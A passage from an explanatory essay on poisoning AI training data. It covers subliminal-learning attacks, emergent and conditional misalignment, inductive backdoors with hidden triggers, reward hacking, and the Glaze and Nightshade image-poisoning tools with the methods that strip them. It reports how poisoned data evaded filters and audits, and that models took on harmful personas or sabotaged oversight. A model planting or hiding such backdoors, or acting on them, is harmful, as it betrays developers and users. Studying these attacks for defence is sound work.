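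Draganov and colleagues then tried to clean the data. They count 11 data-level defences, though one of them deletes a random tenth of the examples and serves only as a control. Some of the others looked for unusual word frequencies or asked a language model to judge the examples. Each of these came in a basic version, for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, and an "oracle" version, for one who knows the method and the target. Another defence had a different model rewrite every answer. These are the average success rates over the four targets:

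| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 57% | 60% |
| Word frequencies, basic | 56% | 63% |
| Word frequencies, oracle | 60% | 61% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 59% | 54% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 52% | 50% |
| Rewriting every answer | 39% | 33% |

The word counts and judges found at most 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. An oracle judge caught every poisoned example when the team rebuilt two earlier covert attacks, so the problem was not simply bad filters. Four statistical methods that look for outliers also failed. A classifier that the team trained on samples of the poison mostly failed too. It stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini completely, but the other three attacks still had success rates of 34 to 56 per cent.

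Rewriting cut the average success rate by about a third in GPT-4.1 and by nearly half in GPT-4.1 mini. Draganov and colleagues understate these reductions by calling them marginal, but the success rate was still far too high for a developer to accept. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that with ordinary number lists, just shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

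This attack depended on the proportion of examples that were poisoned, not the number, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document study. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Unless the team says otherwise, every example in its datasets is poisoned. This helps explain why filtering achieved so little, because a wholly poisoned dataset is still wholly poisoned after a filter deletes 6 per cent of it.

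The attack is therefore of little use to someone who can only slip a few pages into a web crawl. It suits someone who supplies a large share of a fine-tuning dataset, such as a data vendor or the publisher of a useful free dataset. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the owl paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal, have it write useful training data and wait for others to train on that data.

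### Detecting the preference afterwards

Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another, gave poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Asking simple questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, distinguished them much better. A judge model flagged that "something is off" in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30 per cent of tests of the clean one. A third method, in which the auditor starts an answer and the model finishes it, gave mixed results.

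The team then made a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Simple questions and half-finished answers for the model to complete revealed this preference much less often, so the model looks nearly normal to an auditor who doesn't think to mention Reagan.

Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether people could spot the poison. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up investigations found subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. In the pro-British dataset, for instance, the oracle judge picked out some answers with British turns of phrase.

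Such traces would explain why the attack crosses model families, since any model trained on human writing can learn the associations of British English. They would also mean that Phantom Transfer is a different phenomenon from the owl experiment, despite its origins. Draganov and colleagues found a further sign of this when they tried to reproduce their attack with steering vectors. Most success rates stayed below 20 per cent, even though the steered answers expressed the preference openly.

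The filters failed even though readers can often see the preference, because it is easier to tell that a dataset leans towards something than to decide which examples to delete. Suppose a classifier labels 30 per cent of poisoned answers and 20 per cent of clean ones as pro-British. It would be useless as a filter, because it would leave most of the poison and delete a fifth of the good data. But it would flag about 300 answers in a poisoned dataset of 1,000 and about 200 in a clean one of the same size, a difference far too large to be chance, so a developer could reject the whole poisoned dataset. Draganov and colleagues recommend checks on whole datasets, along with records of where data came from and audits of the finished model.

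### From curiosity to attack

Phantom Transfer came out less than seven months after the owl experiment, and two months before *Nature* published the experiment. That same month, another team showed that an attacker might not need to write any data. Feng and colleagues describe the team's method as planting a bias by choosing which examples to keep from an existing dataset.

Draganov and colleagues say they built their attack by modifying subliminal learning, so the work of Cloud and colleagues was clearly their starting point. The original experiment required no rare skill or equipment, only a commercial fine-tuning service and the idea of trying something so unlikely to work. The risk came from the idea itself, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, so withholding the number lists would not have reduced it.

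Defenders could hardly have learned this by inspecting their data, because the data looks clean. A company whose student model turned out misaligned would probably have blamed its filter and built a stricter one. Only a controlled experiment, with identical students and teachers that differed in one trait, could show that the filter was not the problem. Developers needed to know this even if no attacker ever used it. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

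The experiment also showed defenders a precaution they can take. A developer can record which model wrote each dataset and avoid training a student on data from an untrusted model that shares its base model. This takes little effort and should block most of the effect in its original form. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. Publishing the owl experiment was the right decision, because attackers gained less from it than defenders did. The number-list method is unreliable, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that even with a stronger version, the same topic may pass strongly in one training run and not at all in the next.

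Phantom Transfer is harder to judge. It showed defenders that using a teacher from another model family is not enough, and that a filter can fail even when given a full description of the attack. Companies relying on either precaution needed to know that. But the paper also turned an unreliable effect into a method that a dishonest data supplier could use, and the team published the code. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that their own work might also help attackers by showing which training settings are easiest to exploit.

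The openness did have a benefit, because Draganov and colleagues released their poisoned datasets and Feng and colleagues used them to study which training settings strengthen the attack. The readable traces found since then also give defenders a reason to examine datasets as a whole, which had seemed hopeless after the original results. Releasing only the finished datasets to other researchers would have allowed most of this work without giving everyone the program that makes new ones.

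Keeping records of where data came from also works better against accidents than against attackers. A company knows which of its own models generated its training data, but when it buys data or downloads it for free, it usually has to rely on what the supplier says about where it came from.

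## Emergent misalignment and backdoors that models infer

Subliminal learning needs a teacher model that leaves traces of itself in the data. Other researchers have changed a model's whole character using examples without such traces, because the model generalised beyond what any single example contained. Betley, Tan and colleagues found the best-known case by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No".

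### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a vulnerability and no warning about it. They adapted this data from the data behind *Sleeper Agents*. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

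The researchers used three control datasets to find out which feature of the data caused the misalignment. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The third, from Bowen and colleagues' work on poisoning, trained the model to comply with harmful requests. None of these made the model broadly misaligned, though training on lists of "evil" numbers did. The third control distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse a direct request for harm.

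In an experiment by Betley and colleagues on a model without assistant training, the size of the effect depended on whether the code was labelled as written by an assistant or by a second user. With the assistant label, the probability of a misaligned answer was 58.2 per cent after training on insecure code and 2.6 per cent after training on secure code. With the user label, the figures were 5.6 and 1.6 per cent.

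The researchers also managed to hide the effect behind a backdoor trigger.

OpenAI's researchers soon reproduced the result and found that the training data did not have to be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset made it broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

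The researchers propose that the model learns what sort of character would give such answers. They split GPT-4o's activations into separate features and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this "toxic persona" feature more active. Adding the feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them.

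This partly resembles poisoning in which no single example looks harmful. A reviewer who reads one example sees a bug or some poor advice, and a filter for hateful or violent text would pass the entire dataset. But a security scanner could find the vulnerabilities in the code, and a mechanic could correct the advice about cars. Later experiments used examples with nothing wrong in them.

### Old bird names and other innocent facts

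In a second paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and another group of colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. Every training example was a real, harmless name. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that the model took on a broad 19th-century persona, which showed in answers unrelated to birds.

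The same paper used this kind of inference to plant a harmful backdoor. The training data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained GPT-4.1 normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned when a prompt contained the formatting instruction. No content filter could remove an answer like "Wagner" without also removing a lot of harmless text.

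In a full inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour, and neither appears in its training data. The Hitler data included the trigger, a formatting instruction, so the model inferred only the behaviour. The model also inferred only the behaviour in an experiment that Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. The training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and earlier years with dishes from elsewhere. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated subjects whenever the date was in 2027. For instance, it named Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency.

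Mahmoud and colleagues had found five internal features that several ordinary backdoors shared, which raised hopes for a general detector. In the model trained on dishes, those features were not strongly active and did not reliably suppress the bias. Only two features controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector built from known backdoors may therefore miss one that a model infers from facts about a particular subject.

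### Remedies that hide the problem

Developers seemed to have simple remedies for emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to zero. Others suggested diluting the bad data with good data. In a third remedy, inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model should then associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

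Dubiński and colleagues tested all three and found that models which passed the usual tests could still misbehave when a question resembled the bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make money quickly, but it did so 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

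| Training | Model | Misaligned answers in ordinary tests | Misaligned answers with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | The sea or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Request for a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Request for a Python string |
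| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | Request for a Python string |
| Insecure code that users ask for | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | Educational purpose |

The fish recipes meet the full definition of an inductive backdoor, since the training data contained neither the maritime questions nor the misaligned answers. The result in the last row corrects the original study, in which training on insecure code requested for a class had seemed harmless. The correction applies mainly to GPT-4.1, because GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the educational cue.

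To test inoculation prompting, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They tested it on questions with the formatting instruction that had triggered the original backdoor. The treatment failed in one training run of ten. In the other nine, when there was no system prompt, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler, compared with 31 per cent of the time for an untreated model. But when the system prompt contained the inoculation instruction, it did so nearly every time. Telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters also often brought the persona back, apparently because the wording was similar.

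The remedies still helped. Ten thousand helpful chats greatly reduced the misalignment rate, to 0.41 per cent even with the cue, and Dubiński and colleagues say the methods may be worth using if developers know their limits. But ordinary tests may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's figure of zero came from a standard set of questions, none chosen to resemble the bad data.

### A backdoor that needs clean data

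In all these experiments, the bad examples had an effect by themselves, and clean data restricted it to certain prompts. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

Researchers told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the prompts that mentioned another name or no name.

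Longer training did not explain the effect. Students trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture required, never used German, and those trained on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones used it at most 4 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from every example.

They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned. A second set of runs at that share reached only 36.7 per cent, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rise and fall appeared again.

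Old bird names also produced the effect, so it doesn't depend on subliminal learning. The original bird study had found no significant change in Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael before 600 requests answered with old bird names, and the student gave 19th-century answers to 8.1 per cent of general questions that began with the name. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent. An AI judge scored these answers, and it tended to count too many as 19th-century. The team checked 220 answers it had counted that way in a related experiment, and the main human rater agreed on 55.5 per cent of them.

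### Why clean data can strengthen poison

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data that adds a penalty for large coefficients. Every poisoned list has two features that could account for the German trait, the number task and the name Michael. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task, and *m* the part it attributes to the name. A poisoned example has both features and shows the full trait, so *t* + *m* should equal 1. A clean example has only the task and shows no trait, so *t* should equal 0. With *P* poisoned and *C* clean examples, the student chooses *t* and *m* to make this total as small as possible:

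*P*(1 − *t* − *m*)² + *C*·*t*² + *a*·*t*² + *c*·*m*²

The first two terms measure errors on the training data, and the last two are the penalty, which keeps the student close to the original model. The researchers assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because the name is a small part of each example and the student must change more to react to it. For illustration, they set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500.

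Suppose first that there are only poisoned lists. If the student ties the whole trait to the task (*t* = 1, *m* = 0), the total is 50. If it ties the whole trait to the name (*t* = 0, *m* = 1), the total is 1,500. The task gives a much lower total, so the student barely connects German with Michael. A normal conversation has no number task, so the student answers in English.

With 100,000 clean lists added, attributing the trait to the task gives a wrong prediction for every clean list, which raises the total for that explanation to 100,050. The total for attributing the trait to the name stays at 1,500, so the name becomes the better explanation.

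The best fit lies between these extremes. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

*m* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *C*)).

For 5,000 poisoned lists alone, this is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean lists, it is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. The second figure is close to the measured 72 per cent only by coincidence, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and *m* is a share of the trait, not of answers in German.

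When the team replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the student never answered in German. The formula also accounts for this result. The replacement examples don't contain the number task, so they don't increase the penalty for attributing the behavior to it, and *m* stays at about 0.03.

Other results don't fit the formula. It predicts that poisoned lists alone can never raise *m* above *a*/(*a* + *c*), or about 0.03, however many there are. But a small Gemma 3 model learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and with 200,000 it did so every time. The formula also ignores the division of training data into batches, which turned out to matter. It is best read as a simplified hypothesis, which is how Clarke and colleagues describe it.

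### Testing suspect data

Suppose the firm with the gardening assistant buys a dataset from an unfamiliar supplier. A careful engineer fine-tunes a spare model on it, asks the model a few hundred questions and finds nothing wrong. The firm then combines the dataset with its own similar examples and trains the real assistant. If the supplier's examples share a feature that the firm's lack, the firm's own clean data may complete the backdoor. The engineer's test would miss this because the spare model was trained only on the supplier's data.

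A better test would train one model on the firm's data and another on the same data plus the supplier's, then compare them. This costs more, and it still fails if the test questions leave out the trigger. But the trigger has to be something that separates the supplier's examples from the rest, such as a name, a template or a subject. The engineer can therefore look for features that are common in the new data and rare in the old, and put them into the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest doing the same after any attempt to remove misalignment, because cues from the training data brought it back.

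Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features, or making them uniform across sources, before mixing the data. They did not test this. It should work for tags and templates, but a developer can't make all datasets cover the same subjects.

### How useful these results are to an attacker

All these attacks work through fine-tuning, and most need a lot of control over it. Someone who only posts web pages can't use them in their current form. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, or full fine-tuning of larger models.

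As in the owl experiment, the number lists work only if the attacker uses the victim's base model and the victim has similar clean data without the trigger. Each batch must also contain enough poison, and the attacker doesn't control the batch size. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 examples, 400 poisoned lists had no effect and 500 had a small one. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 poisoned lists had no effect either. The bird names don't require a shared base model, but the attacker would still need to guess what the victim's other data looks like.

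Results also vary greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3, which has 14 billion weights, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8, with no clear relation to size. The insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 across the models on the eight questions most researchers use, although it made the models' answers more discriminatory. They trained each model only once on each dataset, and their fine-tuning method may have suited some models badly, particularly Qwen3.8.

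These differences may follow a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's rate of bad behaviour within the training subject closely predicted its rate outside it, and that the relationship was roughly the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. A model that barely learned the narrow behaviour would therefore show little bad behaviour on other subjects. An attacker could use this relationship to predict how much the bad behaviour would spread, but only after measuring how well the victim's model had learned the poison.

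Small effects deserve extra suspicion. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but innocent data. The misalignment rate was 5.9 per cent for unpopular tastes in art and 4.5 per cent for crude bodily humour. This weakens Betley and colleagues' conclusion that a dataset "must latently encode malicious intent", and it means that an attacker who expects a few per cent of bad answers might do as well with innocent data.

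For most purposes a simpler attack would work better. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5-turbo needed no more than 90 openly poisoned examples, while Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 lists for a similar result in a different model. Li and colleagues describe an attack triggered by a topic. With 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data poisoned, it succeeded 64 to 72 per cent of the time in three small models. A saboteur who wants insecure code can train a model to write it. He gains nothing if the model also starts praising Nazis, because it would then be withdrawn.

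The extra effort produces poison that a reviewer can't recognise, which helps a supplier whose data will be inspected. The attack can instil harmful traits as well as harmless ones like speaking German. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used lists from a misaligned teacher. When the clean lists came from the original model, as a victim's own data might, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the name Michael peaked at 33.6 per cent. Conditional misalignment is useful even to a careless attacker. If he slips bad examples into a dataset, the victim's good data may hide the damage from ordinary tests, though he then can't choose exactly what will trigger the misalignment.

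### Misalignment without an attacker

These findings are more useful to developers than to poisoners, because the same problems can arise by accident. A company may fine-tune a model on buggy code or bad advice that nobody checked. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and be rewarded for cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

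Accidents of this kind seem to cause milder misalignment than the artificial data used in experiments. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but did not make it broadly misaligned. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the model had become slightly incoherent after training. The same work also gave developers a warning sign to watch for, because the toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from normal ones and sometimes became more active before the usual tests showed a problem.

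Anthropic has already put some of this research into practice by using inoculation prompting to train its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. In their experiments, models trained with this method still gave some misaligned answers when shown the inoculation prompt. Training a model on answers it had written itself, as happens in reinforcement learning, reduced this side effect but did not remove it. In one test, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that an effective prompt can be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the protection. *Inoculation Adapters*, a 2026 paper on an alternative method, also reports surprising backdoors after inoculation prompting, and fewer with its own method.

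Clarke and colleagues point to another possible accident. Some companies train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If a model specialised in law has an unnoticed bad trait, its outputs act as the poison, the other models' outputs act as the clean data, and the subject of law becomes the trigger. The finished model would misbehave only on legal questions, so an evaluation that left out law would miss the problem.

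A developer can miss severe misalignment even when nobody is trying to hide it. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found in its models. The company could not identify a single cause, so this is not a confirmed case of emergent misalignment.

Clarke and colleagues admit that their method could make poisoning more effective and harder to detect, and they published the code. They argue that publication does more good than harm because the effect can occur naturally and defenders need to know about it. Their argument is sound, but they omit one way that secrecy helped defenders. Attackers who tested their poison on its own would have seen the same 0 per cent as a careful developer, and would probably have given up. Now they know to test it in a mixture. This loss to defenders is small,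 because only suppliers of fine-tuning data could exploit the knowledge, while any company that screens datasets one at a time needs to change its procedure.

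## Glaze and Nightshade: poisoning tools made for artists

A group of computer scientists at the University of Chicago wanted as many people as possible to use their attacks, whereas most of the researchers in the earlier cases hoped nobody would use theirs. The Chicago group released two free programs, Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024, that alter an artist's pictures so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them.

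Glaze obstructs people training a model to copy one artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage the large models that companies train for general use.

### How Glaze disguises a style

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion make pictures from written prompts. A user can get a generator to imitate a particular artist by fine-tuning it on about 20 of the artist's works, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Artists asked the Chicago lab for help in 2022. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the concept artist Karla Ortiz said she would love a tool that made generators produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt.

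*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for disguising an artist's style from image generators. A generator represents each picture internally as a list of numbers, called features, and two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different features. Glaze makes a temporary copy of an artwork in another style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting of the same scene, then looks for small changes to the original's pixels that bring its features closer to the copy's. The copy differs from the original mainly in style, so the changes mainly disguise the style. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures learns a muddled mix of the two styles.

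The researchers showed artists imitations beside the originals and asked how well the protection had worked. With Glaze, 93.3 per cent rated it successful, compared with 4.6 per cent without. When only a quarter of the pictures used for fine-tuning were protected, 87.2 per cent still rated it successful. The protection also counted as successful if the imitation was ugly, which is reasonable when the imitator wants something to sell. More than 92 per cent of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post pictures altered to this degree by Glaze.

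An artist has an advantage that most poisoners lack, because anyone who wants to imitate her needs her pictures, and she decides what to post. But Glaze can't protect pictures that people copied before she started using it, and an established artist may have hundreds of such pictures online.

### How Nightshade changes a concept

Using Glaze's method, the lab needed about 800 poisoned pictures to corrupt one concept in a general-purpose model, hardly fewer than a crude attack needs. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reduced that to about 100.

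To attack the concept "dog", Nightshade alters photographs of dogs so that a model detects the features of cats, though a person still sees dogs. The captions still read "dog", so a model trained on the photographs learns to connect the word with cats. Anyone who then asks it for a dog may get a cat. The attack is not a backdoor, because it has no secret trigger.

The attack exploits what the researchers call concept sparsity. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pictures, and found that more than 92 per cent of concepts were each linked to less than 0.04 per cent of the pictures. A poisoner who wants to change what a model generates for "dragon" has to outweigh only the pictures connected with dragons.

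The Nightshade researchers tested the attack on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures, and further trained three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 new pictures each. After poisoning a concept, they generated 1,000 pictures of it and had an image classifier label them. They defined the attack success rate as the share of pictures labelled as something other than the concept. For clean models, this share was below 8 per cent. They also had 185 people rate how well the pictures matched the prompt.

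With 50 poisoned pictures, the success rate was 70 to 80 per cent, and with 200 it was above 84 per cent. The crude attack, which puts the caption "dog" on pictures of cats, needed 500 to 1,000 pictures. When the researchers made the poison with one model and used it on another, 200 pictures still succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time.

The damage spread to related concepts. The researchers measured how far apart concepts are in the model's own representation of words, and got these average success rates in Stable Diffusion XL:

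| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also spoils images generated for "puppy" and "husky", so a user can't avoid the problem by choosing a related word. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist whose name is far from that phrase in the model's representation.

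Stable Diffusion XL got worse at everything, including concepts nobody had attacked, after an update that included 25,000 poisoned pictures, 100 for each of 250 concepts. It did worse on two standard measures of quality than an image generator from 2017. But if the update was the same size as in the other tests, the poisoned pictures made up a fifth of its data.

### Why 100 pictures may not be enough

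The figure of 100 also depends on the size of the update. If the 100,000 new pictures had the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetic, fewer than 40 of them would have shown any one of the less common concepts, so the poisoned pictures would have outnumbered the clean ones by more than two to one. Even so, they overrode what the models had learned earlier from an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept. But a company that updates its model with 100 million pictures would include far more clean pictures of every concept.

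Shan and colleagues measured this effect in the model they trained from scratch. The number of poisoned pictures needed for 90 per cent success rose in proportion to the clean pictures of related subjects, and averaged about 2 per cent of them. The nearly constant count found for language-model backdoors doesn't hold here, because clean pictures of dogs contradict the poison. Applying the 2 per cent rule to a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic gives the following estimates:

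| Concept | Related clean pictures | Poisoned pictures needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| Fantasy | 282,000 | about 5,600 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

Nobody has tested the rule at that scale, but it suggests that a lone artist could have little effect on such a model, while thousands of artists drawing dragons might have some. Nightshade helps artists act together without knowing each other. The Nightshade team's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that the attack is strongest if every picture of a concept shifts towards the same false one, such as all cars towards cows. The user enters a one-word tag for what is in the picture, and the guide describes no setting for choosing the false concept.

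### Poisoning as self-defence

Artists usually refuse AI training by joining opt-out lists or by using a file on their website to ask crawlers to stay away. Companies can ignore both, and artists can't check whether they have. Shan and colleagues argue that poisoning gives companies a reason to comply, since a poisoned model is hard to repair except by going back to an older version. They hope this will lead companies to negotiate licences. The team told DailyAI that they aim to make unlicensed data more expensive, not to break models.

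Ben Zhao, who leads the lab, has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in a lunch that somebody keeps stealing, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The comparison leaves out the customers of a company that trains on stolen pictures. They took nothing, but they are the people most likely to notice the poisoning, for example when a schoolteacher asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat.

Shawn Shan, lead author of both papers, acknowledged in an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that there could be collateral damage, but he thought it acceptable because artists have so little power against AI companies. That is a serious argument if the companies suffer most of the harm and can avoid it by respecting artists' refusals. It is weaker if the harm falls on a university group or a small developer who uses a public dataset and lacks the resources to check it. Even a developer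 who obeys every opt-out may collect a poisoned picture from a fan's page, because copies that other people post may not carry the artist's opt-out.

The user guide advises artists not to label treated pictures, because trainers would filter them out and the poison would fail. If the aim were only to keep a picture out of training, filtering it out would be a success. Shan and colleagues themselves say that a detected poison acts as a "do-not-train" filter. The advice makes sense only if the aim is also to harm models whose makers don't notice the poison. In Scientific American's *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence*, the reporter Lauren Leffer called the tools self-defence but added that they were "also a little bit of offense".

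Vandals could use Nightshade too. The usual reply, reported in Tech Newsday's *Researchers launch Nightshade to protect artists’ copyright*, is that seriously damaging a large model would take thousands of poisoned samples. The 2 per cent rule supports this, but it means artists would need thousands too. Supporters can't claim that a small number of samples is enough to protect artists while also arguing that misuse would take thousands.

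The law gives little guidance on these tools. Zhao told UChicago News that he wanted to help enforce copyright, but copyright protects particular works, not styles, so Glaze protects something the law mostly doesn't. Nightshade is closer to enforcing a legal claim, though a disputed one. In June 2025, Stability AI was fighting a copyright claim by Getty, and Disney and Universal had just sued Midjourney. Those lawsuits concern whether companies may train on the pictures, not whether artists may poison them. Some critics quoted by DailyAI liken Nightshade to a cyberattack. An artist could answer that she only posted her own picture and the company chose to take it.

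### Removing the protection

Shan and colleagues themselves tried several ways of defeating Glaze, and more than 85 per cent of artists still rated the protection successful. In one test they compressed the protected pictures, trained a model on them and then cleaned up the imitations with an upscaler, a program that sharpens and enlarges images. Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr instead added noise to the protected pictures and ran the upscaler on them before training, to remove the disguise.

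The researchers told the Glaze Project about their attack, "noisy upscaling", before publishing. The project thanked them and confirmed that the attack significantly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on the second. It released version 2.1, which is more resistant. It also noted that the attack removes some of the artist's own detail along with Glaze's changes, which hurts imitations of textured work more than those of flat, smooth styles such as anime.

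The two sides mainly disagreed about whether to offer imperfect protection at all. According to the lab, Hönig and his co-authors think it is worse than none. The lab compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. It said artists would update their tools and treat their pictures again.

The comparison fails on one important point, because an updated spam filter stops the next message, but an updated Glaze can't protect a picture that an imitator has already saved. The imitator can keep the picture until someone finds a way to remove the protection. The defender therefore has one chance, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) points out.

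Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented a stronger attack in *LightShed*. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could make as many poisoned pictures as they liked and train a neural network to recognise the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network reconstructs the suspected changes, *d*, in each picture, *x*. If *d* contains more information than a set threshold, the program treats the picture as protected and subtracts the changes, leaving *x* − *d*. This works because the tools' changes are more regular than the pictures they are hidden in.

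LightShed identified 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade pictures in its tests and flagged no clean ones. The best-known filter that Shan and colleagues had tried, which checks whether a caption matches its picture, found 47 per cent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean ones. If LightShed did as well on the open web, it would miss two of every 10,000 poisoned pictures, so artists who needed 100 in the training data would have to get a company to collect 500,000.

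A company could use LightShed just to find protected pictures and exclude them from training, as the artists asked. It could also use LightShed to remove the protection and then train on the pictures. The artists can't tell which a company has done.

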